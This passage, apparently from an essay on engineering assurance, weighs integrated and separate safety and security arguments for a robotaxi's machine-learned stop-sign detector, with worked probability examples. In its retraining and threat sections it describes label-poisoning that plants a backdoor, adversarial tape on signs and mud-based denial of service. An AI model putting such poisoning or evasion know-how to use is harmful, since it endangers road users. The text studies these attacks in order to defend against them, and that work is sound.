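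Separate teams could each approve or object to the pull-over rule without seeing the other's reasons. In a single argument, the rule appears both as a protection against a missed sign and as a cause of the second hazard, the unexpected stop, so someone has to weigh the benefit against the risk.

Netkachova and Bloomfield observe that companies also do not want to pay twice for assurance, or discover late in a project that their safety and security requirements conflict. One of Bloomfield's lessons from railway work is to start on security as early as possible, because a part that matters little to safety can matter a great deal to security. The taxi's passenger screen might be such a part if it shares a network with the driving computer.

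### Abstract diagrams and real attackers

One reported weakness of STPA-Sec is its high level of abstraction. It is meant to draw out security requirements during the conceptual stage of development, according to a presentation at the symposium of INCOSE (2021), the professional body for systems engineering. The taxi's control diagram, for example, shows the sign detector's report only as an arrow, but an attacker needs to know whether the report travels by cable or wireless link, which software handles it and who has the password.

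Other researchers have tried to fill this gap. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) describes a successor called STPA-SafeSec, which maps the abstract control structure onto real components. In *Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis using a Model-Based Methodology* (2022), safety analysts use STPA to find loss scenarios for Apollo, a self-driving system, and security analysts then look for threats that could cause each one. Because the security analysts can trace every threat back to a loss, they can argue that they have covered the attacks relevant to safety. However, the argument may miss attacks that use a scenario the safety analysts did not list.

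That problem is worse because attackers enter the analysis so late. Thomas's newer procedure for the last step is partly meant to help beginners who get stuck there and to let reviewers find missing scenarios. If analysts run short of ideas at this stage, the hostile causes may get one line each. "Someone has covered the sign with tape" describes both a bored teenager and an engineer who has bought the same detector, tested 500 patterns and chosen the one that fools it most often. An attack tree would separate the two and show what each needs. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) reports a similar comparison on autonomous vehicles, in which STPA-Sec was strong on social and organisational causes, while a rival method, CHASSIS, focused more on what attackers might do.

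Supporters can reply that the company doesn't need to know every attacker if it removes the weakness they would all use. The map check works against the teenager and, at first, against the engineer. But the engineer is an adaptive attacker and will target the map next, so the company then needs a threat model that covers her. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud accept this and add threat models to the safety case. The loss of detail therefore comes more from thin analysis than from using a single argument.

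Another complaint is that STPA-Sec neglects security problems that do not affect safety, and *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* gives data confidentiality as an example. In PeerJ's *Review History*, one of the paper's reviewers doubted that a lack of detail about information technology was a limitation and preferred to call the new method a change of scope. Leveson's definition can also cover confidentiality, because the company can list the theft of passengers' travel records as a loss. Some secrets do affect safety, and Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud warn that leaked product details could help someone prepare an attack.

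### One claim, different evidence

The harder problem is that a heading such as "any cause" may hide the need for different evidence. For example, suppose that in the map check the camera misses one sign in 1,000 and the map omits one in 200 (both figures are invented). If the two failures are independent, the taxi misses a sign on one approach in 200,000. A reviewer might accept that figure for every cause in the row, from branches to tape.

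But an attacker can tape over a sign and forge the notice that removes it from the map. Both protections then fail on every approach to that junction. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud warn that security considerations challenge the independence of safety barriers for this reason. Ordinary change can also make both protections fail together, because a temporary sign at new roadworks may look unusual and be missing from the map. The company can estimate how often that happens by surveying roadworks, but it cannot learn from a survey what a determined attacker could do.

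Like Qi and colleagues, Blokland and Reniers (2020) consider past data a better guide to accidents than to attacks. In their chapter, *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, which is in the same book as Leveson's, they recommend other tools for attacks, such as game theory. Menon and Vidalis add that an accident is usually visible at once, whereas a security breach can continue without anyone noticing. A year without a reported missed stop is therefore some evidence that dirty lenses are not causing missed stops, but weaker evidence that nobody has tampered with the labels.

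Leveson would answer that none of this affects the search for hazards or the choice of protections. That is often true, as the centrifuge limiter shows. But a protection may work better against some causes than others, and a safety case has to show how well it works. Her claim that intent is irrelevant is convincing for the first three steps of the analysis, but much less so for the evidence at the end.

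She also reports that the system-theoretic and integrated approaches did better than traditional ones in all of about a hundred comparisons. This record is striking, but she is the method's chief developer, and her chapter does not give separate results for attacks. The US Air Force has adopted a modified version of STPA-Sec as the baseline for its new cyber-defence teams, according to Sustainability Leaders Network's *William Young*, a biography of STPA-Sec's creator. This shows that large organisations can use the method, but it does not show that the method finds more attacks. Security-informed safety has an even shorter record. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, called such safety cases "still novel" and noted that many decisions in them rely on expert judgement.

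The best reply to the objection about evidence is that a single argument can have branches. The company can keep one claim, that the taxi stops at stop signs, and one list of hazards, but require two kinds of evidence for each protection. For the map check, these would be a survey of how often the camera and map fail together in normal service and a trial in which skilled people try to make both fail. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud do something similar when they give harmless and malicious events their own claims. Branching keeps most of the benefits of a single argument, but it also brings back, one level down, much of the division that supporters of separate arguments wanted.

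## The view that two arguments should exchange findings at set points

The third view, from the University of York, is that two teams should each build an argument and agree in advance when each must tell the other what it has found. Johnson and Kelly (2019) proposed this in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, calling the approach independent co-assurance and the agreed moments synchronisation points. The taxi company's safety engineers would keep studying lenses and new cities, and its security engineers passwords and poisoned labels, but a change to either argument could trigger a check of the other.

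### Why neither isolation nor a merger

Johnson and Kelly object to isolated teams mainly because the teams discover their conflicts late, when changing the design costs more. Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess (2018), in *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering*, describe how this can happen even when security engineers join a project at the start, if they propose mechanisms without considering effects on safety such as an unreasonable delay. When a sign is reported at 40 metres, the taxi's computer has roughly half a second to react. A security check that took 0.3 seconds per image would use more than half of that time, and the safety team might not find out until the first track test.

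Merging the work has other drawbacks. Joint workshops take a lot of time and assume that everyone present is competent to contribute. Security teams are often much smaller than safety teams, so their members can't attend as many meetings. An engineer who assesses the other field without help may be overconfident. A single risk score for both fields loses too much information about uncertainty. In the doctoral thesis *Assuring Safety and Security*, Johnson (2020) adds that the two fields differ in goals, styles of argument and risk appetite, and that their work may start months apart.

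Several of these are staffing problems, which a rich company could solve by hiring. Johnson and Kelly also point out that several major security patches can come out before one joint analysis is finished, and money is less help with that.

### Two arguments with the same skeleton

The teams need to find what they need in each other's work, so Johnson and Kelly take five principles that earlier researchers had drawn from software safety standards and reword them for security. They number the principles "4+1" because the last sets how much confidence the other four require. The taxi entries below are invented.

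| Principle | Safety argument | Security argument |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements address the software's part in hazards or vulnerabilities | Report a stop sign 40 metres before the line | Load only software that the company has signed |
| The detailed design keeps the intent of each requirement | The camera and detector together are fast enough for 40 metres | The signature check covers camera firmware too |
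| The software meets the requirements | 18 failures in 30,000 recorded approaches | Hired experts fail to load unsigned software |
| Engineers find and reduce new dangers that the software creates | The taxi brakes for a stop sign on a poster | A test port lets outsiders alter images |
| Confidence matches the software's share of the risk | The detector gets more tests than the passenger screen | The signing key gets more scrutiny than the cabin lights |

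Johnson and Kelly admit that this looks like an exercise in renaming. Its practical benefit is that a security engineer who opens the safety argument knows where to look for the requirement that a new attack might defeat. The shared layout doesn't make the evidence in the two columns comparable, though, so it would be a mistake to add the 18 failures to the results of a break-in attempt.

### What passes between the teams

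Johnson sets out five steps. The teams first agree on goals, vocabulary and synchronisation points. Each team then maps its own process and builds its own argument. After that, the teams link their findings and update the links when something changes. The shared vocabulary can include two definitions of "risk" as long as everyone understands how they relate. The links record what Johnson calls interaction risks, whose causes lie partly in the other team's field.

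The safety team can give the security team a fault tree, which shows the combinations of failures that are enough to cause an accident. A simple tree for a missed stop might show that the vehicle fails to stop if the brakes fail, or if the camera misses the sign and the map also omits it. An attacker would therefore need to defeat either the brakes alone or both the camera and the map. Nigam and colleagues suggest using such trees to choose targets for penetration tests. They warn that the frequency scores in safety tables are of little use to security engineers, because those scores estimate the frequency of faults, not attacks.

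The security team also has to report its findings to the safety team. Nigam and colleagues argue that if the security team concludes that an intruder can easily set off an airbag, the safety team can no longer call the airbag safe.

Johnson worked out six synchronisation points for EULYNX, a European project to standardise railway interlocking, the equipment that prevents conflicting train movements. The safety and security teams first agree on goals and terms while they write the safety plan. Later the safety team tells the security team which assets matter most and what would happen if they were lost. The security team adds to the hazard records, revises them as its analysis proceeds, and finally supplies evidence that its controls work.

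In another exercise, Johnson linked published hazards and threats for a hospital infusion pump and found three interaction risks that the source guidance had not listed. One involved a low battery, which the safety analysis rated as a moderate hazard. The makers might therefore not have built the battery system to the highest standard, and an attacker could exploit that weakness across many connected pumps. Johnson did the linking alone and from documents, so the exercise shows that links can suggest new risks but doesn't show that two busy teams would find them.

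### The 2025 guidance

The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association of safety engineers, published a fuller version of the method in March 2025. *Through-Life Co-Assurance of System Safety & Cyber Security* (2025) notes that the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) had published a code of practice with shared principles, and that some industry standards required the two fields to interact, but that there was little help with structuring a joint case. Slides from DistriNet, a research group at the Belgian university KU Leuven, list the code's principles, which include board-level accountability for both safety and security, and an open culture that still keeps some things confidential. The club's guidance extends the code's technical principles and uses Johnson and Kelly's framework to build the case, from the system's concept to its disposal.

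In 2025, members of the SCSC were still developing advice on how to evaluate risks where safety and security meet, including trade-offs between them, according to the club's project page, *Security Informed Safety Working Group*. They had paused work on mapping the two vocabularies, although Johnson's method begins with a shared vocabulary. A team could therefore learn from the club how to organise an exchange, but not yet how to settle a disagreement that the exchange brought up.

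### Retraining and poisoned data

Nigam and colleagues use an emergency door to illustrate a conflict between protective measures. The door lets people out during a fire but may also let intruders in. Retraining the sign detector likewise protects against one danger but may create another.

Suppose the road authority's new stop sign now appears on 8% of approaches, and the detector misses it 5% of the time. It misses the old sign 0.06% of the time, so the overall miss rate is 0.92 × 0.06% + 0.08 × 5%, or about 0.46%, more than four times the company's limit. The safety team wants to retrain at once on fresh pictures from the taxis. If retraining cuts the miss rate for the new sign to 0.1%, the overall rate falls back to about 0.06%.

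An outside firm labels the new pictures, and one of its workers plants the yellow-square backdoor by mislabelling 40 of them. The retrained detector may still pass every test, so the safety figures would improve on the day the attack succeeds. The security team could ask for two weeks to check the labels. But if the fleet makes 6,000 approaches a day, the old detector would miss about 330 extra signs in that time.

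At a synchronisation point, the safety team would explain how urgent the new pictures are, and the security team would say which labels it can't vouch for. They might agree that the company's own staff will relabel the pictures, and that the taxis will avoid streets with the new sign until the work is done. The company would lose some fares but avoid both the extra misses and the unchecked labels.

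Johnson and Kelly do not discuss retraining. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, one of Qi and colleagues' examples, is a documented case of a similar failure. It picked up abusive language from its users. Tay was an easier target than the sign detector because the public could influence it directly, without having to get past a labelling firm.

### Security patches and safety tests

Suppose the supplier of the camera's software issues a security patch every two weeks, and the safety team needs three weeks to repeat its tests. If the team tests every patch, it falls another week behind with each one, and after a year the newest approved software is more than four months old. The team could instead skip to the latest patch after each round of tests, but each approved patch would still reach the taxis three to five weeks after release. In the meantime, attackers can study the patch to learn what it repairs.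 Installing patches untested is also risky. A rapidly distributed internal file, for example, disrupted Cloudflare's network.

The links between the arguments can shorten the tests. If they show that the miss rate depends on the camera's image processing but not on its password check, a patch to the password check may need only a short test. The team could replay the 30,000 recorded approaches through the old and new software. If the images were identical and arrived as quickly, the count of 18 failures would still hold. A patch to the image processing would need the full three weeks of testing, and the taxis might have to run with the camera's wireless link switched off until the tests were finished.

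Johnson describes a much longer delay in the case of Aurora, a weakness in the protection of electric power grids. Testers at the Idaho National Laboratory used it to wreck a 27-tonne generator in under four minutes. Six years later, only two suppliers of protective relays offered a device to prevent the attack. Johnson notes that repairs to safety-related systems can take years, partly because significant changes must be certified again. But one of the test's directors also had trouble persuading policy makers that the danger was real, so certification probably explains only part of the delay.

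The SCSC newsletter *Safety Systems* (2025) reports on a workshop about managing change, where participants discussed regulations that lag behind changing technology and security threats. The organisers concluded that safety engineers need new tools to keep up.

### Openness and secrecy

Regulators want a safety argument they can follow. Johnson and Kelly point out that a clear argument also gives attackers a "blueprint" of the system's weaknesses.

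Suppose the taxi company publishes details of all 18 failures, and 11 of them happened with a low sun behind the sign. Reviewers need this information to judge whether the recordings include enough evenings. An attacker could also use it to choose the junctions and times at which a small piece of tape might be enough to cause a failure. Even test results for dirty lenses, which seem harmless, could help a vandal work out how much mud would cause one.

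The security team can review the safety argument at a synchronisation point before publication. The company might then publish the claim, the method and the total of 18, and show the full list only to the regulator and a few outside reviewers. Johnson and Kelly's framework includes steps for restricting information. However, restricting it leaves fewer people able to scrutinise the argument, and Johnson relies on outside scrutiny to find mistakes.

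Restrictions can also fail by accident. In 2014 someone asked the US Department of Homeland Security for documents about Operation Aurora, an attack on Google. The department mistakenly sent 840 pages about the unrelated generator weakness, and a video of the test also became public. Johnson uses the episode to show how hard it is to judge whether, and how, an attacker might use leaked information to cause an accident, though it does not establish that anyone did.

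### Safe stops and denial of service

The rule that a taxi pulls over when its lens is too dirty seems to cause little disruption if the safety team considers only ordinary dirt. Suppose the company has 60 taxis, each lens gets too dirty once in 100 hours of driving, and a cleaner needs 40 minutes to reach the taxi and wipe it. On average, 0.4 taxis are out of service at any time.

The security team would instead calculate how many taxis an attacker could keep off the road. If a person with a bucket of mud stops one taxi every five minutes, and each is out for 40 minutes, that person keeps eight taxis off the road at a time. Eight such people could halt nearly the whole fleet. Once the teams compare figures, they might fit a washer that clears the lens in a minute, so that each attacker using mud would keep only 0.2 taxis out of service on average. An adaptive attacker would switch to paint,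 and the security team would have to raise the matter again.

Aurora shows that attackers can turn a protective device against the system it protects. The relays were meant to keep the generator from connecting out of step with the grid, and Johnson identifies this safety measure as the new route for attack.

Security measures can create hazards as well. *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025), from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, gives a railway example. Shutting down a service that is under attack cuts off information that signallers and drivers need for safety. Their workarounds add to their mental load and make errors more likely.

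### Who decides

A synchronisation point reveals a disagreement but does not settle it. Nigam and colleagues suggest either finding another mechanism or deciding which concern has priority. The lens washer is an example of another mechanism. There may be no alternative to a patch that closes a serious security hole but alters the camera's images, and then someone has to decide whether the taxis run without the patch, run with it untested, or stay in the depot.

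Johnson argues that assurance needs an integrator, much as a system needs an engineer to make its components fit together. The IET code makes the board accountable. A board can't meet for every patch, so the taxi company's directors would have to set rules in advance. For example, the security team might be allowed to take taxis off the road but not to install untested software.

Practitioners have asked for more help with this. Johnson analysed 611 public comments on a draft of the IET code and found that trade-offs and decisions were the most frequent topic after risk. Some commenters questioned whether safety should always come first. At a workshop with 12 British nuclear inspectors, Johnson also heard that safety cases tend to have clear owners, but that the person who carries out a security plan often didn't write it. So an integrator might struggle to find anyone on the security side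 with the authority to compromise.

### Evidence from practice, and the cost to a small team

Evidence that such exchanges work is thin. The project's head of safety found Johnson's railway analysis informative but said security staff needed to be involved. Johnson acknowledges that a proper evaluation would follow real projects over a long period, which was not possible for the thesis. Dstl reported in November 2025 that interest in combining the two fields had not yet produced useful tools and practice in British defence.

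Dstl paid a supplier to build and try out a tool that brings together safety, security and human factors, the study of how people use a system. The supplier had expertise in all three and help from two software developers. It spent about a week writing requirements for software to track deliveries by drone. Dstl then checked the result against a list of what it had expected to see. The result covered everything on the list for organisation, nothing for military doctrine, and between 50% and 69% in the other areas that applied.

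Some of the faults arose because people did not exchange information well. Team members occasionally misunderstood what colleagues from another field meant by "risk". One engineer could not use the tool and sent in contributions separately, and the final document listed failures that did not match those in the shared model. The trial tested a joint tool rather than two separate teams, and Dstl thinks better time management and more access to defence experts would have improved coverage. Still, if people working on one small document lost track of how its parts connected, two departments could easily do the same.

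In a small company, the extra work would fall most heavily on the security team. A start-up might have three safety engineers and one security engineer, and retrain its detector every month. If each new version required six exchanges, and each exchange took two days of preparation and discussion, the security engineer would spend 12 of about 20 working days a month on them. The nuclear inspectors raised the same worry about extra work on small projects. Johnson lets each organisation choose how many synchronisation points to have, and suggests dealing with the most severe risks first and keeping shared decisions to a minimum. The start-up might hold one exchange before each retraining and call another only when a change affects a linked claim.

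### Replies from the other two camps

People who want a single argument can say that set points come too late. Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher, in *Impact of security on safety*, consider separate treatment "no longer feasible" and put experts from both fields into the same hazard study. In such a study, someone could object to the pull-over rule while the team was still writing it. Exchanging findings also doesn't help when both teams overlook the same risk, such as the well-meaning engineer who loads unapproved firmware. Johnson concedes that the method deals mainly with risks people can infer from what they already know.

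The two sides are closer than this suggests. Johnson adds a further argument about the interaction risks, which resembles a single argument on a smaller scale. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend reviewing the hazard analysis periodically and whenever new information about threats arrives, and each review is much like a synchronisation point. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether security engineers should attend the whole hazard study or contribute only at agreed moments. The second may be the only realistic choice for a company with one security engineer.

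Stating the assumptions in each argument would remove only some of the need for exchanges, though supporters of separate arguments may think it would remove all of it. The safety team could write down that it assumes approved software and honest labels, and leave the security team to prove both. This would deal with the poisoned pictures, provided the security team finished its proof before retraining. It would not reveal the weakness in the pull-over rule, because every assumption in the safety argument could be true while eight people with buckets of mud kept the taxis off the road. The company would still not know how long to wait for proof that the labels are honest while the old detector misses two dozen extra signs a day.

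## Whether a likelihood can be given for each cause

To decide how long to wait for proof about the labels, the company would need to compare two risks. One is that the old detector misses about 24 extra signs a day, based on test results and traffic counts. The other is that somebody has poisoned the labels, and the company cannot estimate how likely that is from either source. If only one of the causes has a frequency, a safety case cannot add the two together, which is a large part of the reason for arguing about them separately.

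### Hazard analysis and threat modelling

| | Hazard analysis | Threat modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in | The design, the operating domain, experience with similar systems | The design, the assets an attacker would want, known weaknesses |
| Asks | What happens if this output is late, wrong or missing? | What could someone with this access change, and what would that make possible? |
| Produces | Hazards and their causes, often with a tolerable frequency | Routes of attack, the access each one needs, and assumptions about bought-in parts |
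| For the taxi | The detector may miss one sign in 500,000 | A labeller can plant a backdoor without going near a taxi |

The systems-theoretic analysis, which brings in attackers only at its last step, falls somewhere between the two columns.

Hazop teams ask whether outputs could be late, wrong or missing. For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, would add prompts such as "is a lie" and "is biased". Hazard analysis also covers misuse that the makers can foresee, but as Zhao notes, analysts do not typically ask whether there is an attacker.

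In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) show how to set a tolerable failure frequency for a learned component. They trace each hazard back through a chain of events, join the chains into a fault tree, and divide the tolerable accident rate among the events at the bottom. Suppose the taxi company will accept one missed stop in 100 million approaches. The map omits one sign in 200, so if the map and the camera fail independently, the detector can miss at most one sign in 500,000.

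A threat model usually doesn't give the likelihood of an attack. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, ask security teams to list the assets of an AI system, such as its training data, the model and the test results, and to record how each known weakness would let someone read or alter them. The team then checks whether those weaknesses together give an attacker what a particular attack requires. Test results are on the list because they show an attacker where the model is weak. The team must also write down and justify its security assumptions about parts that the company buys and cannot inspect.

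The two procedures can look so similar that some standards use the same scoring for both. Braband (2017), in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, describes a draft industrial standard that scored likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the scores. The scores are only ranks, so a "likely" attack, scored 4, is not necessarily twice as probable as an "unlikely" one, scored 2. The draft failed its vote. Braband also doubts that past data can supply real probabilities, because targeted attacks do not happen at random and the risk can change immediately when someone discovers a new weakness.

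### Three measures of loss

Three formulas show what we would have to measure to support each kind of claim. As before, *L* is the detector's loss on image *x* with correct answer *y*, and θ is the model's parameters, which are now fixed. *P* is the distribution of test images.

1. Average loss under the tested distribution: E_P[*L*(θ, *x*, *y*)]
2. Largest average loss over a set 𝒬 of shifted distributions: max over *Q* in 𝒬 of E_Q[*L*(θ, *x*, *y*)]
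3. Average of the worst loss an attacker can force on each input: E_P[max over δ in Δ of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*)]

For the detector that missed 0.1% of signs by day and 2% by night, for example, the first quantity is the overall miss rate, which is about 0.2% with 5% of the test approaches at night.

For the second, someone has to say how far the distribution may shift. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) let the user choose which conditions may vary and what fraction of the test data to keep, then find the subset of that size with the highest average loss. If only the time of day may vary and the fraction is a tenth, the worst tenth contains all the night approaches and an equal number by day. Its miss rate is 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 2% = 1.05%. Keeping a tenth means assuming that no condition becomes more than ten times as common.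 The customers who wanted rides home from bars broke that assumption by raising the share of night approaches from 5% to 60%, a factor of twelve.

*Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation* (Khim and Loh, 2018) uses the third quantity for attacks on a finished model. Suppose Δ allows one strip of tape covering at most 2% of the sign, and testers find a strip that causes a miss on 30% of the recorded approaches. The third quantity is then at least 30%, and a better attacker might find strips that cause misses on more of them.

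This 30% is the share of approaches that would fail if an attacker had tampered with every sign in the city. It does not predict how many signs anyone will tamper with. A company that listed 0.2% and 30% side by side as two failure rates would be comparing the frequency of failure with a measure of exposure to attack.

### Three million approaches without a miss

Now suppose the company builds a much better detector and its taxis make three million approaches without missing a sign, which would take 500 days at 6,000 approaches a day. If the true miss rate is *p* and the approaches are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* approaches is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the formula in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). At a miss rate of one in a million, the chance of no misses in three million approaches is about 5%. The company can therefore give one in a million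 as a 95% upper bound on the miss rate, which is within its limit of one in 500,000.

| What happens after the trials | Upper bound on misses | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 1 in 1,000,000 | None |
| No kind of image becomes more than ten times as common | 1 in 100,000 | Images in use are as frequent as in the trials |
| An attacker chooses one image in 10,000 and always succeeds | About 1 in 10,000 | Images arrive regardless of the detector's weaknesses |
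| A new sign design appears on one approach in 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | The trials included every kind of image |

In the second row, each image that the detector would miss becomes at most ten times as common, so the miss rate rises at most tenfold. Fifteen million clean approaches would bring the bound back within the limit, but driving them would take nearly seven years.

More driving does not help against the attacker. The bound is now 0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.000001, and almost all of it comes from the first term, the share of images that the attacker chooses. A pattern that might have appeared in the trials once in ten billion approaches now appears once in 10,000, a million times as often. Qi and colleagues warn about this kind of jump.

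The last row has no attacker, but its bound is just as bad. A cap of ten times the old frequency does not help with a sign that never appeared in the trials, because ten times zero is still zero. Subbaswamy and colleagues give a medical example of this limit, in which data from an emergency department cannot reliably show how a model will perform in intensive care. The detector may well recognise the new sign, but the three million approaches are no evidence that it will.

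Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, build this pessimism into a calculation for a stop-sign detector on German roads. They want fewer than two dangerous misses per 1,000 signs, with 99.99% confidence. If the car never leaves its intended conditions, the detector passes with fewer than 149 misses on 100,000 test images. But the car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs, so they allow for one in 2,000 signs falling outside those conditions and assume that the detector misses all of them. Testing then has to show a miss rate below 0.15% instead of 0.2%.

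They treat labelling mistakes in the test images in a similar way. If one label in 1,000 is wrong and each wrong label hides a miss, the detector must show fewer than 64 misses instead of 149 (without the allowance for France and new signs). This assumes the worst about every wrong label, so it would cover a dishonest labeller as well as a tired one, provided the company knew how many labels were wrong.

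The calculation is the same for unfamiliar signs as for the attacker, but the share comes from a different source. Kläs and colleagues estimate theirs from fleet locations, the past rate of sign changes and expert judgement, and admit that statistics alone will not usually provide it. The taxi company could also ask the road authority for its replacement schedule, but no comparable schedule is available for attacks.

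### Frequencies from the street

Even the bound of one in a million depends on the trials having the right mix of images, just as the overall miss rate depended on the share of night approaches. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows that testers can correct for a wrong mix afterwards if they know the true one. For example, a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs scores 94% on pictures that are 90% cats and 10% dogs. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and weighting the results by those proportions gives 90.7%, the right figure for German cats and dogs.

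Engineers call the frequencies of the inputs in real use the operational profile. Dong and colleagues base a reliability estimate on it. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often an input falls into each cell and how often the model errs there, then multiply the two figures for each cell and add up the results:

λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

Here λ is the chance that the next input causes an error, Opᵢ is the frequency of cell *i*, and λᵢ is the error rate inside that cell. For the taxi, one cell might hold all the nearly identical pictures of one clean sign at noon.

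The method needs some strong assumptions. Photographs have so many possible cells that Dong and colleagues can test only a sample of them. In cells without data they take the model's own majority answer as correct, and they concede that this fails wherever the model is badly wrong. They also assume that every input within a cell is equally likely, which is reasonable for specks of dust and small changes in the light, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random. If one picture in 100,000 in a cell causes a miss, λᵢ is 0.00001 for ordinary noise but 1 for an attacker who can search the cell and reproduce that picture.

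Dong and colleagues also found a trade-off between resisting attack and ordinary accuracy when they trained a small wheeled robot to recognise five traffic signs, including a stop sign. Adversarial training lowered its average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that a loss this large may reduce reliability in normal use, even though the robot resists attack better.

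Logs from real driving may record a failure but not its type. For example, a log might show four errors in 50,000 decisions without indicating whether the software missed a danger or braked unnecessarily. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) find that such data can support dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives a related warning that no single starting assumption is the most pessimistic for every question.

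Salako and Muhammad also say that successive decisions are at best approximately independent. The taxi company's three million approaches might consist of 10,000 approaches to each of 300 junctions. If the outcome depended entirely on the junction, the company would effectively have only 300 trials, and its upper bound would be one miss in 100.

### Why testing alone is not enough

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that testing could show that a critical system is safe, even if nobody ever attacked it. Airliners must fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. If nothing else is known about a system that has run for *n* hours without failing, it has roughly an even chance of running for another *n*. Showing the airliner rate this way would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years, and more than a century even with 1,000 copies running at once. Bloomfield and Rushby think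 the public may demand something similar of driverless cars.

Aircraft makers avoid the problem by examining the design. If that examination makes them 95% confident that the system has no faults, *n* hours without failure support a prediction of about 10*n* more. Ten thousand hours of testing can therefore support 100,000 hours in the first year of service, and that year's record can support the next year's flying. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that early users face more risk than later ones but argue that the risk is tolerable throughout.

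This method does not work for the sign detector, because nobody understands its inner workings well enough to be 95% confident that it has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby think such understanding is not currently feasible for machine learning. They prefer to surround the learned part with simpler systems that engineers can examine.

They group safety and security together under dependability, but their staged method still needs an argument that the future will resemble the past. They say this argument must deal with, among other things, changes in the environment, software updates and "security exposure". So both ordinary change and attack can undermine a record of safe driving, however long it is.

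### What a company can claim about attack

Some analysts do assign probabilities to attacks. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) describes a framework that does so for the number of future attacks and the proportion that succeed. The probabilities express the assessor's uncertainty, given what they know. The taxi company's head of security might put the chance of a serious attempt next year at 20%, and could sensibly budget on that basis. But another expert might say 2%, and a year without an attempt would do little to show who was right. Braband accepts such estimates for business risks but thinks they are hard to defend before a safety authority when lives are at stake.

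A claim about what happens if someone attacks is easier to support. Suppose the company hires people, gives each of them tape and four hours but no copy of the detector, and all 300 of their attempts fail. If the attempts are independent, the same formula as before gives a 95% upper bound of 1% on the chance of success per attempt. The claim has to include the limit on effort, because at 1% per attempt someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The claim does not cover someone who has a copy of the detector.

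German railway engineers have a scheme for stating which attackers a system must resist. In Braband's account, they score an attacker's resources and know-how from 2 to 4 and combine the scores into a required level of protection. The level falls by one if the attacker has to come to the site, would leave a trace or could do only limited damage. Under these rules, the passer-by with tape would start at level 2, and the engineer who has bought the same detector would start at level 3. Lowering the level because the attacker has to come to the site makes more sense for equipment behind a locked door than for a sign on a street corner.

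The company can also make a claim about effort, for example that its testers found no way to fool the detector with less than six weeks' work. Needing that much work may deter someone who has little to gain. But once somebody posts a working pattern online, everyone else needs only to print it, so the claim should state how much work it takes to repeat an attack as well as to invent one.

This also limits how long the claim lasts. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) notes that people expect a certified safety case to stay valid until the system or its use changes significantly, whereas security arguments have to withstand faster change. Claims about ordinary change expire too, but Kläs and colleagues assume that the share of unfamiliar conditions grows over time, so their bound gets steadily worse and the company can plan new tests. A claim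 about attack can fail without such warning, so it needs a date, a software version and a list of events that would cancel it, such as a published attack on a similar detector.

Conditional claims can help the company decide what to do about the labels, even though nobody knows how likely a labeller is to be dishonest. Suppose the outside firm has labelled 20,000 new pictures. Checking them all would take two weeks, and the delay would lead to about 330 extra misses. Checking 1,500 at random would take about a day and lead to about 24. If someone has mislabelled 40 pictures, and the checkers recognise a wrong label when they see one, the sample check has about a 96% chance of catching at least one. An attacker who needed only ten pictures would escape detection nearly half the time, so the company also has to find out how few pictures are enough to plant a backdoor.

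### A difference of kind or of degree

The mathematical difference is one of degree. Khim and Loh show that the third quantity, the average of the worst loss on each input, equals the second quantity for a particular set of shifted distributions, roughly those that someone could produce by altering each image within the allowed limits. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) treats both quantities as attacks. In one, the adversary alters each data point after seeing it, and in the other, the adversary shifts the whole distribution after seeing the model.

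In practice, the treatment of accidents and attacks also overlaps to some extent. The lowest security level in the industrial standard that Braband uses covers "casual or unintended" violations, and railway safety standards already cover more than half of that level's 41 requirements. Some hostile acts even have a usable frequency. The city could count how many stop signs acquire stickers each year, and as long as the people who put them there ignore the taxis, that count is as good a guide to likelihood as a count of overgrown branches.

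The difference becomes one of kind when the cause responds to the detector. Branches do not become more common because the detector handles them badly, so the company can measure before launch how often they appear and use that figure afterwards. An attacker who learns of a weakness will use it more often, and may stop when the company fixes it. The company's decisions, including what it publishes about its tests, therefore change how often the attacks it is trying to estimate occur. This year's attackers also know more about the detector than last year's did, so last year's count of attacks may not predict this year's.

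The line between causes that can be given a likelihood and those that can't is therefore close to the line between ordinary change and attack, but not identical. Careless vandalism can have a rate, while a new sign design may have no bound until the company has tested it. For the engineer who has bought a copy of the detector, the safety case can state what she would need for an attack and how long it would take her, but it should give no frequency for her attack.

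## Whether test results for one cause are evidence about the other

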